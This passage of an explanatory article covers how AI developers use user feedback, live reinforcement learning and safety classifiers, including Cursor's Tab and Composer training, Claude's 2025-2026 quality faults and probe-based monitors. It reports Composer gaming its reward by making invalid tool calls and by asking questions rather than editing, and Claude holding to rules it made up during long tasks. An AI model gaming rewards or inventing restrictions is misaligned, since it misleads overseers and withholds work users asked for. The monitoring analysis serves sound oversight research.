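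Training is the riskiest use of thumbs-up ratings because it makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned them, whereas a reviewer can ignore a misleading one. Companies often train on ratings indirectly, through a preference model, which learns to predict which answers people prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and had the preference model choose among them. When it chose from more answers, the rate of disempowering ones didn't fall, nor did it rise much. So this preference model didn't correct the behaviour, though raw ratings might reward it more strongly.

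Some of the behaviour may not need correcting. In one of the prompts, a tired user with a deadline hasn't eaten by 1 p.m. and begs the AI to decide what to do first. The preference model scored a reply that ordered the user to eat higher than one that gave much the same advice but left the decision to the user. Many sensible people would agree with that ranking. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings may partly reflect people's lasting wish to defer to someone else.

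OpenAI still considers the ratings useful in training, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A cautious company could have people review the answers that got a thumbs-down and train only on the faults they confirm. It would also need a test that doesn't depend on ratings, such as one using the Reddit posts, to decide whether the new model is fit to release.

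## Cursor and feedback inferred from what users do

People who never rate an AI's output still respond to it, and a code editor can record many of their responses. Cursor, an editor with built-in AI, has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it in the file. The programmer can press the Tab key to accept the edit or keep typing to ignore it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company trains Tab on these choices. The model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. By comparison, the Google developers in the previous section gave about 200 ratings in nine weeks.

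Cursor uses reinforcement learning. In a simplified version of its reward, the model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion when *p* is above 25% and showing nothing otherwise. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on jumps to other places in the code.

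This kind of training needs fresh data, because after each update the recorded choices are about the old model's suggestions. Cursor releases each new version to users and collects their responses before the next update, a cycle that takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but received fewer unwanted ones. Cursor doesn't give the acceptance rate, but if it was 30% before the change, the number of rejected suggestions fell by about 30%.

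### Why acceptance rate is a poor target

Suppose a programmer pauses 1,000 times. In 100 of these pauses the next edit is obvious, and the programmer would accept a suggestion 95% of the time. In another 300 the figure is 60%, and in the remaining 600 it is 10%. Three tools with the same predictions but different levels of caution would perform like this:

| When the tool makes a suggestion | Shown | Accepted | Rejected | Acceptance rate | Total reward |
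|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Only when nearly certain | 100 | 95 | 5 | 95% | 70 |
| When acceptance is likely | 400 | 275 | 125 | 69% | 175 |
| Always | 1,000 | 335 | 665 | 34% | 85 |

The most cautious tool has by far the highest acceptance rate but helps only about a third as often as the middle one. Its suggestions are probably less useful too, since obvious edits are often quick to type. Cursor's simplified reward favours the middle tool because one accepted suggestion offsets three rejected ones. A programmer who hates interruptions might give rejections more weight.

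GitHub has published figures for a similar feature in Copilot, its coding assistant. In an A/B test, the November 2025 model showed suggestions 24.5% less often and the acceptance rate rose by 26.5%, so developers accepted about 4.5% fewer suggestions in total. The higher acceptance rate alone therefore doesn't show that the model helped them more. The new model may still be better, since developers had complained of too many suggestions and now hid them about 26% less often.

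Acceptance rate also ignores how much a suggestion contains. GitHub at first optimised Copilot for acceptance rate, but realised that this could favour short, simple suggestions. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a switch to several measures, including "accepted and retained characters", the text that a developer accepts and doesn't later delete. A new model raised this count by 20%. But rewarding length can encourage padding. An early version of the model filled long completions with comments, and GitHub had to penalise unnecessary ones. A count of retained characters wouldn't necessarily reveal this padding, because developers may not bother to delete a pointless comment.

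### Whether the work lasts

Cursor also has a coding agent, which can edit several files in response to one request. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe Keep Rate, the fraction of the agent's changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. Keep Rate falls when a programmer accepts code in a hurry and rewrites it the next day.

However, code can survive because it is good or because nobody has looked at it since. Some projects also change much faster than others, so a survival rate is more informative when compared with that of human code in the same project. *Will It Survive?* (2026) made this comparison for 648,959 lines in 215 open-source projects and found that developers did not modify agents' code sooner than human code. The comparison still can't distinguish sound code from neglected code.

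Reporting a rate together with a count avoids the problem in the table above. Cursor does this for Bugbot, which looks for bugs in proposed code changes. Kaplan reports in *Building a better Bugbot* that the share of flagged bugs that programmers fixed before merging their code rose from 52% to over 70% between July 2025 and January 2026. The number of bugs flagged per review also rose, from 0.4 to 0.7. Programmers therefore went from fixing about 0.2 flagged bugs per review to about 0.5, so the rate did not rise simply because Bugbot flagged fewer bugs.

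Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, treats the unfixed bugs as false alarms. This understates Bugbot's accuracy, because a programmer with a deadline may agree that a bug is real and merge the code anyway. Bugbot now also learns from a more unusual signal that Zhao describes, human reviewers' comments about problems it missed. Acceptance, survival and fix rates can't reveal those problems.

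### How Composer learned to avoid bad scores

By March 2026, Cursor was also training Composer, the model behind its agent, on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then runs the new version on fixed tests to catch any serious decline and releases it if the results are good.

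In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These gains are small, and Cursor gives no margin of error. The measures are also close to what the training rewards. OpenAI's test of the April 2025 update had the same weakness. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so the training can't reward code for lasting a month.

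Composer twice learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work. It uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Invalid calls therefore never earned a negative reward, so Composer learned to make them on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

In the other, subtler case, part of the reward came from Composer's edits, and it got no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't penalize asking too many. The share of responses containing edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed the drop through its monitoring and changed the reward. By then, Composer had become like the most cautious tool in the table. A reward of zero for doing nothing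 makes sense for unrequested suggestions, but not for an agent that someone has asked to do a job.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks less likely to succeed, because real users are less forgiving than a simulated test. They add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want. That condition failed in the second case, as Cursor discovered from a separate figure, the editing rate. In *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, Jain describes the sensible precaution of looking for consistent movement across several live measures instead of optimising any single one.

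### Verdicts in the next message

A chatbot has no accept button, but a user's next message may show what they thought of the answer. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for five kinds of feedback:

- praising the answer
- rephrasing the request
- pointing out that the answer is wrong
- explaining how to correct it
- asking for something that the answer left out

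Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. Liu and colleagues read 34 conversations from WildChat and found feedback in the second message of 30. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from the same collection, and it found negative feedback in 17% and positive feedback in 1%. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap, because Liu and colleagues counted a reworded request or a request for more detail as negative feedback, while Peng and colleagues looked for explicit verdicts. Even the lower estimate is about 30 times the share of turns that Google's developers rated.

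Detecting the feedback automatically is harder than the examples suggest. Two of Liu and colleagues' annotators agreed fairly well on which messages contained feedback (a kappa of 0.70), but GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback that people had marked, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Most of the messages contained feedback, so a detector that always answered "yes" would have been right more often. A better model helps. Peng and colleagues used the larger gpt-oss-120b, read 200 of its labels and judged the positive and negative ones mostly correct, but they don't report its recall.

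### Whether training on follow-ups helps

Liu and colleagues took WildChat answers that users had complained about and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, either with or without the complaint as input. They then trained Vicuna-7B, a small older model, on each set and used GPT-4 to score the trained models on two benchmarks.

| Training data | Short questions (MT-Bench) | Longer, harder questions (WildBench) |
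|---|---:|---:|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New answers written without the complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers written with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Training on the complaints improved the model's answers to short questions but made its answers to the harder ones in WildBench worse. One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that WildBench requests are already precise, and a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow them less closely.

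Peng and colleagues got better results by training a reward model on 186,000 examples to predict how satisfied a user would be with an answer. They used its scores to train Llama 3.1 8B, which raised Llama's average on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6. A conventional reward model, trained on human comparisons between pairs of answers, raised it only to 60.4. For the same amount of data, feedback from more users also produced a better reward model, which is an advantage of live traffic over a small group of paid raters.

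But their data also shows that a few bad labels can do a lot of damage. Users sometimes complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a harmful request. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 of these cases, about 0.3% of the data. In tests where refusing was right, the correction raised the share in which the smaller version of their reward model preferred the refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. But on harmless requests, the share of tests in which the reward model preferred the helpful answer fell from 97% to 72%.

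Praise can mislead in the same way. Liu and colleagues found that users often praised a model for complying with an inappropriate request, and that in one dataset many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get around a model's safety rules. A company that rewarded all praise would train its model to comply with some of these attempts.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid labelling messages as positive or negative. They show the model the user's follow-up and measure how this changes the probability of each token in its original answer. The training signal for a token is

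log [P(token | conversation, follow-up) / P(token | conversation)],

where each probability also depends on the answer's earlier tokens. Suppose a user wants only "yes" or "no" to whether water is wet, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects. Given the objection, the extra words become less probable, so their signal is negative and training makes them rarer.

The method produced modest gains. Training on 14,000 conversations that other researchers had selected for feedback raised Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval, which compares models' answers, from 49.3 to 51.9. Training on 14,000 random conversations raised it to only 50.7 and made the model slightly worse at maths and coding. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method also can't distinguish an honest correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

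### What silence means

Most users neither praise nor complain, so an operator who wants to use all the data has to decide what their silence means. Heule and Katz, who also use a language model to read replies to Cursor's agent, call moving on to the next feature a strong sign of success and pasting an error report a sign of failure. The prompt in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) likewise lists moving on as positive feedback. For code suggestions, silence is a negative sign. RLinf's open-source imitation of Cursor's Tab training, described in *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds.

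Both rules are reasonable guesses, but they will count a good suggestion as rejected when the programmer stops to answer the phone, and a false answer as approved when a chatbot user believes it and moves on. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method is safer here because an unrelated follow-up changes the probabilities very little and so has almost no effect on training. It still gets no feedback from people who leave without writing again.

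Acceptance can be just as ambiguous. Someone may press Tab out of habit and fix the code afterwards, and some physicians sent faulty AI drafts to patients unedited. Continued use is an even worse sign of quality. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), training a chatbot to get more replies or longer conversations tended to make its messages more controversial or unfriendly, possibly because people are more likely to reply when provoked.

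Behavioural data is most useful for comparing versions of a product. To use it as a measure of quality or as a reward, an operator needs to check what each behaviour means. For example, experts could review a random sample of cases in which users moved on and count the wrong answers. Cursor did something similar for Bugbot by asking programmers whether they had fixed the bugs that its judge model marked as fixed. Heule and Katz report no such check for users who move on.

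## Claude's quality faults of 2025 and 2026, and the users who reported them

Users who write in can describe exactly what went wrong, so an operator can learn more from them than from users who leave silently. Anthropic has twice needed such complaints to find faults that its own checks had missed. In August and September 2025, three server bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. In March and April 2026, three changes made some answers worse in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic explained the two episodes in *A postmortem of three recent issues* and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

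| Fault | Dates | Known reach | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | From 5 August 2025, with a fix from 4 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Corrected routing |
| Nonsensical tokens in answers | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Some Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 requests | Reversed the change |
| The likeliest token disappeared | Late August to 12 September 2025 | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | Reversed the change, then replaced the method |
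| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Claude Code users who kept the default, as most did | Restored the old default |
| Lost reasoning in resumed sessions | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Sessions left idle for over an hour | Fixed the bug |
| Limit on the length of replies | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Claude Code users on three models | Removed the instruction |

The routing error is the only fault for which Anthropic gives a share of traffic. Shorter requests began going by mistake to servers set up for a coming version of Sonnet 4 that could read a million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine change to how servers shared traffic made this far more common. The routing was "sticky", so a user who reached the wrong server would probably stay on it for follow-up messages. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Some users had a run of bad answers while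 others saw nothing wrong, which made the complaints look contradictory.

The second bug came from a misconfiguration on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting.

The disappearing token was the hardest fault to trace. Before choosing a token, the software finds the most probable candidates, and Anthropic used a fast approximate method for this. In December 2024 its engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes vanished, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper bug in the approximate method. After that, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and even turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic found the bug in Haiku 3.5,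 then noticed that users' complaints about Opus 3 matched it too. It now uses an exact method, which is slightly less efficient.

The 2026 faults were in the software around the model. Claude Code sometimes reasoned for so long that it seemed frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium. Another change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after an hour away, but it deleted reasoning on every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. To make Opus 4.7 less wordy, Anthropic also instructed it to write at most 25 words between tool calls, which made its code worse.

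### Why nothing looked broken

On 27 November 2026, requests to Claude Fable 5.2 began returning errors. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) shows a fix in place six minutes after the first public notice, whereas the routing error of 2025 lasted a month. Software can count failed requests, but a request that gets a poor answer still counts as a success and usually takes a normal amount of time. Lowering the default effort was meant to shorten response times, so it would even have improved a chart of them.

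Claude Code normally saves money by storing text that the model has already processed, but the bug in resumed sessions kept making that text unusable. Anthropic believes this is why some users hit their usage limits sooner than expected. A chart of wasted processing in resumed sessions might have exposed the bug without anyone having to judge the model's answers.

Anthropic also tests changes on benchmarks, has engineers try them and releases them to a small "canary" group first. In 2025 these checks missed the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Short tests may be especially likely to miss such faults. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), which checks whether hosted models behave like the originals, found little association between serving faults and accuracy on a set of hard science questions, but the most pronounced faults coincided with falling pass rates on longer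 command-line tasks.

In 2026 the session bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only after a user had been away for an hour, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most sessions. The length limit passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic later removed individual lines of the instructions and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. The drop appeared in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which made it less likely to be a chance result among many tests.

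The change in effort was a different kind of mistake. The tests had correctly shown that it made answers slightly worse, but Anthropic thought users would accept that in return for speed, and many didn't.

Privacy rules made the 2025 bugs harder to investigate. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so an engineer could know that answers were getting worse without being able to examine a bad one. When users report a bad answer, they also submit the conversation as evidence.

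### How a fault hides in an average

Suppose 10% of answers normally fail, and a faulty server that handles 2% of traffic fails 40% of the time. The overall failure rate rises by 2% of 30 points, or 0.6 points, to 10.6%. To detect a rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂, an operator needs roughly

*n* = 6.2 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

scored answers from before the change and as many from after it. The 6.2 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and gives an 80% chance of catching a real fault. Here *n* is about 32,000. If a judge model does the scoring, catching 80% of bad answers and passing 95% of good ones, the number rises to about 68,000.

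If the operator instead compares the faulty server with the others, the rates are 40% and 10%, and about 23 accurately scored answers from each group are enough. A random sample of 1,150 answers from all traffic would contain that many from the faulty server.

An operator usually doesn't know which server or version is at fault, so it has to check many groups, and this produces false alarms. With 200 combinations of server, model and software version, a 5% false alarm rate means about ten false alarms in every round of checks. A stricter threshold can keep the chance of any false alarm in a round near 5%, but it raises the number of answers needed per group to about 70, which is still very few.

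The same arithmetic may explain why complaints about the routing error jumped at the end of August. Anthropic hasn't published how much worse the misrouted answers were. If they also failed 30 percentage points more often, the original misrouting rate of 0.8% would have raised the overall failure rate by only 0.24 points, and detecting that would have taken nearly 200,000 scored answers from each period. At the peak rate of 16%, the rise would have been 4.8 points, detectable with about 580 scored answers from each period.

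An operator can also get more out of a fixed set of test questions by comparing the old and new versions question by question. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapt a test from 1947 that ignores every question on which the two versions agree. If *b* questions went from right to wrong and *c* from wrong to right, the size of the change in standard errors is approximately

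(*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*).

For example, the old version might get about half of 10,000 questions right. If the new version gets 550 questions wrong that the old one got right, and 450 right that the old one got wrong, accuracy falls by one point. Comparing only the two totals, as if they came from separate sets of questions, gives a fall of 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The paired formula gives 100 / √1,000, or 3.2 standard errors, which is strong evidence of a real decline. Kübler and colleagues could confidently detect drops as small as 0.3%.

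This only works if the test questions reach the faulty part of the system. In August 2025, a test on a separate, healthy server would have missed the routing error no matter how many questions it contained.

### Testing the live service and releasing in stages

After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests that would run continuously on the live service. It also added a check for unexpected characters and planned better tools for investigating users' reports. These measures may have helped the company quickly rule out a fault in its servers in 2026. But a test that sends questions straight to the model would miss a bug triggered by leaving a Claude Code session idle for an hour. To catch that bug, a test has to use the product as customers do, with the public version, the default settings and long sessions with breaks.

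Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public. It also said it will test every change to the standing instructions on each model separately, and will gradually release any change that might make Claude less capable, after a waiting period.

A gradual release is most useful as an A/B test in which the operator chooses the first users at random. Comparing this week with last week is less reliable, because people may be asking harder questions. The operator also knows which users have the change, so the overall average won't obscure a fault for long. The waiting period matters for faults like the session bug, which an hour-long trial couldn't have revealed.

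Even a careful trial can miss a problem that depends on two changes. The routing error was small until the traffic change more than three weeks later, and either one alone might not have looked alarming. The operator therefore needs to keep testing after a release is complete.

The volume of changes makes this harder. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes*, describes a two-week effort to speed up Anthropic's website that averaged more than 200 changes a day. Knowing the day a fault began could still leave hundreds of possible causes, unless each trace records the versions and settings behind the answer.

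### Written reports as a fault detector

OpenAI used such records in October 2025, when users complained that Codex, its coding agent, had got worse. Tibo (2025) explains in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* how the team changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had handled it. The engineers were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. The team also tested each type of hardware and every recent version of the software, and moved all of OpenAI's staff to the same setup as customers.

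Sorting complaints by symptom can make a fault easier to detect. Suppose an operator normally gets 100 written reports a day, one of which mentions foreign characters in an English answer. If a bug adds seven more reports of foreign characters, the total of 107 is well within ordinary variation, but eight such reports would happen by chance on only about one day in 100,000.

Anthropic says it found the 2026 faults with the help of users who ran its feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples. But it was slow to act on the complaints. It began investigating in early March and published its explanation on 23 April, seven weeks after it lowered the effort setting. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need information while a fault is happening. That would also help the operator, because users who know what changed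 and when can write more useful reports. A notice inside the product isn't always enough. Anthropic had announced the lower effort setting in a dialog box, but one user on the forum Hacker News noticed it only after losing about a day to bad output.

### Telling a fault from a rumour

Users frequently complain that a model has got worse, and they are often wrong. In the Hacker News discussion where Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, posted as bcherny, one user pointed out that such complaints go back to GPT-4 and attributed them to rising expectations, as people impressed by a new model give it harder tasks and then notice its failures.

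The Codex investigation partly supports this view. Tibo reports no single large fault to explain a steady decline. The team found several smaller problems, including slightly worse results on older hardware and a bug that made answers switch language mid-sentence in less than 0.25% of sessions. In a growing share of sessions, Codex also ran short of context space, summarised the conversation and continued from the summary. Tests confirmed that its work got worse as these summaries added up. Some users' results may really have worsened even though the model hadn't.

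But an investigation that finds no large fault can still miss one. According to johnzfitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a Codex release on 1 October 2025 contained a fault that OpenAI's report at the end of that month didn't mention. In January, johnzfitch sent OpenAI an explanation of the cause, a way to reproduce the fault and measurements of its effect, and OpenAI fixed it.

Careful users can also correctly notice a problem but mistake its cause. In April 2026 an analysis of Claude Code's logs, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, received wide attention. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, the analysis found that Claude had begun reading less code before editing it, and attributed this to Claude reasoning less. bcherny replied that a new setting had hidden the reasoning from the stored logs, so its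 absence there was weak evidence that Claude was reasoning less.

That objection doesn't rule out the change in how Claude read and edited files, which anyone with old logs could check. Anthropic's three faults don't fully explain this change, because the analysis dates it to late February, before any of them. A separate change in February, which let the model decide how long to reason, may have contributed.

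Old logs are valuable because people don't reliably remember how good a model used to be. The most convincing complaint includes a task that the product used to handle, a saved result from that time and several new attempts with the same settings, since answers vary between attempts. A fault is much more likely if the failures began on a particular date or disappear when the user changes version or server.

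*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites tests by the security company Veracode as evidence of worse code. Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. These rates are nearly the same, and they can't show whether Claude Code got worse during March.

A model's confession is even weaker evidence. In November 2026, some users accused Claude of deliberately sabotaging their work. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) reports that the company denied the accusation. Several accusers relied on Claude's statements about its own actions. 凤凰网's *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026) quotes the software founder Drew Breunig, who objected that models nearly always apologise when challenged, even if they were right. Anthropic attributed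 some of the behaviour to overcaution, with Claude holding too firmly to rules it had made up during long tasks. If so, those users had noticed a real problem but mistaken it for sabotage.

Anthropic's claim that it never intentionally degrades its models doesn't settle the matter either. It lowered Claude Code's default effort knowing that the answers would be slightly worse, and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes how it retreated in June from hidden restrictions that affected AI researchers. Many users suspected that the real motive was a shortage of computing power. The suspicion was reasonable, since all three of the 2026 changes were meant to save time or tokens, but Anthropic denies it and nobody has produced direct evidence for it.

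Outsiders can detect some unannounced changes to hosted models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly requests a single token from a model and records the probabilities of the possible tokens. Hourly checks of 189 model services over more than four months found 37 suspected changes. The method costs about 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for a method that uses benchmark questions. It works only where the provider reveals these probabilities, and it can't show whether a change made the answers worse. But investigators can compare the date of a suspected change with the dates of users' complaints.

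## Two experiments on how far a safety filter's alarms can be trusted

Programmers complain when a coding agent gets worse, but someone who gets a chatbot's help with a fraud has no reason to, so the operator has to look for such conversations, usually with a safety classifier. An alarm from the classifier can block an answer or send the conversation to a human reviewer, so the operator needs to know how often the alarms are right. One paper from the summer of 2026 presents a way to set the alarm threshold so that false alarms stay below a chosen limit, and another from the same summer presents a way to estimate whether each verdict is wrong.

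### Three kinds of classifier

The traditional kind learns fixed categories. Its developers label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a policy, then train a small model to reproduce the labels. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, such a classifier is never given the policy and has to infer it from the examples. It is fast and cheap to run, but developers must retrain it whenever the policy changes.

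A newer kind of filter reads the policy each time it runs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of free models released in October 2025, takes a written policy and a piece of content, reasons about them and returns a verdict. A gaming forum could give it a rule about posts on cheating and reword the rule the same day. But the reasoning takes time and computing power. OpenAI uses a similar internal model called Safety Reasoner, and in some launches safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total compute.

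These models also make many mistakes. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model scored 46.3% on an internal test, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. The test is strict because it supplies several policies at once and counts an item as correct only if the model's verdict is right under all of them. With ten policies and independent errors, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each would score 46.3%. Still, OpenAI has found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than one that reasons from the policy. Writing the policy is also hard, and OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) reports that even experienced teams often struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules.

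The third kind is a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The model computes these anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google DeepMind's best probes detected requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

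*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe from the AI company Reflection AI that scores every token and slows the model's output by 0.6% when the probe runs on its own chip. With both set to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult harmless conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and a large language model reading the text caught 72.7%. The comparison may favour the probe, because it was trained on labels written by a language model and the test passages seem to have been labelled the same way.

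| Kind of classifier | Cost and speed | What a change of policy requires |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed categories | Cheap and fast | New labels and retraining |
| Reads a written policy | Expensive and slower | Rewriting the policy |
| Probe | Almost free, and can score each token as it appears | New labels and retraining, plus access to the model's activations |

### Why most alarms are false

In the first section's example, a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% had a precision of about 8%, because only one conversation in 1,000 was harmful. If only one in 10,000 were harmful, the same classifier would flag 90 of the 100 harmful conversations in a million and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only 0.9% of its alarms would be correct.

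The effect of rarity is easier to see with odds:

odds that an alarm is true = odds of harm × (recall / false positive rate).

When one chat in 10,000 is dangerous, the odds of harm are 1 to 9,999. An alarm from the classifier multiplies those odds by 90, but it would have to multiply them by 9,999 for half the alarms to be true. To meet that requirement with a recall of 90%, the classifier could flag no more than about one harmless chat in 11,000. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, derives the required multiplier for any yes-or-no classifier and gives it as 99 when 1% of cases are positive.

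Precision therefore depends heavily on what the operator counts as harm. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can foresee harmful behaviour, assumes that 8% of cases are harmful, based on the share of malicious queries in earlier studies. At that prevalence, the same classifier would have a precision of 89%. A company that quotes this figure for rude or mildly improper requests should expect a far lower one for plans to kill someone, because those are much rarer.

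The alarms are useful even when only 0.9% of them are correct. A flagged chat has about a 1 in 112 chance of being dangerous, compared with 1 in 10,000 for a random chat, so reviewers should start with the flagged chats. But an operator that closed every flagged account would punish more than 100 innocent people for each dangerous one.

### A cheap filter before a stronger one

Operators can remove many false alarms by sending flagged chats to a second, better classifier. Suppose the first filter catches 95% of dangerous chats and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. The second catches 95% of the dangerous chats it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

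| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---:|---:|
| All chats | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged by the cheap filter | 95 | 19,998 |
| Flagged by both | 90 | 200 |

Together, the two classifiers catch as many dangerous chats as the single classifier did, but raise 200 false alarms instead of 10,000. Precision rises to 31%, and the more compute-intensive classifier processes 2% of the traffic.

The second filter will probably make more mistakes than this example assumes, because the harmless chats that reach it are the ones that already look suspicious, such as a crime novelist's questions about poison. If it wrongly flagged 10% of them, it would raise about 2,000 false alarms and its precision would be 4%. It also can't catch the five dangerous chats that the first filter missed, so the first filter should have high recall, even if it raises many false alarms.

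Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system of this kind for Claude. A probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The probe's flags don't trigger refusals by themselves, so it can be oversensitive. Anthropic's previous system raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The new one adds about 1% to computing costs, and it refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of live traffic. At that rate, a million chats would produce about 500 wrongful refusals. If 100 of those chats were dangerous and the system caught every one, five of every six refusals would still be mistakes.

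Google DeepMind's version has two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower one, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. Kramár and colleagues found that consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on 8% of prompts gave fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea within a single probe, which starts with a simple calculation and adds more complex terms only while the result remains uncertain.

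### Setting the threshold

Setting a filter's threshold means deciding how many false alarms to accept for each additional attack caught. Google DeepMind's researchers chose a threshold that minimised a weighted sum of error rates. They weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are rare. They gave much less weight to false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks.

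A threshold can fail when the traffic changes. One of the probes that Kramár and colleagues tried flagged 1.1% of short harmless prompts but 82% of very long harmless ones. The researchers had trained it and set its threshold on short prompts only. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of the short prompts and 1.2% of the very long ones.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) replace the weights with a statistical guarantee in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. At each step of an answer or conversation, another model scores how safe the text looks so far. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold.

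To set the threshold, the operator needs a calibration set of conversations with correct labels. Suppose it contains *n* safe conversations, and a given threshold would wrongly flag *k* of them. For a false alarm limit of ε, the method picks the highest threshold for which

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ ε.

With 99 safe conversations and a limit of 5%, *k* can be at most 4. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the next conversation, which the operator hasn't seen. The same procedure can limit the share of unsafe conversations that the monitor misses, using the unsafe conversations in the calibration set. But the operator can't choose both limits freely, because a threshold that misses fewer unsafe conversations also raises more false alarms.

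This guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, so an unlucky set can still produce too many false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues also offer a stricter version, which keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit for, say, 90% of possible sets but needs a more cautious threshold and usually more data. Both versions assume that the calibration conversations come from the same distribution as the live ones.

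They tested the method on three collections:

| Collection | Source of the safety score | Share of bad cases caught |
|---|---|---|
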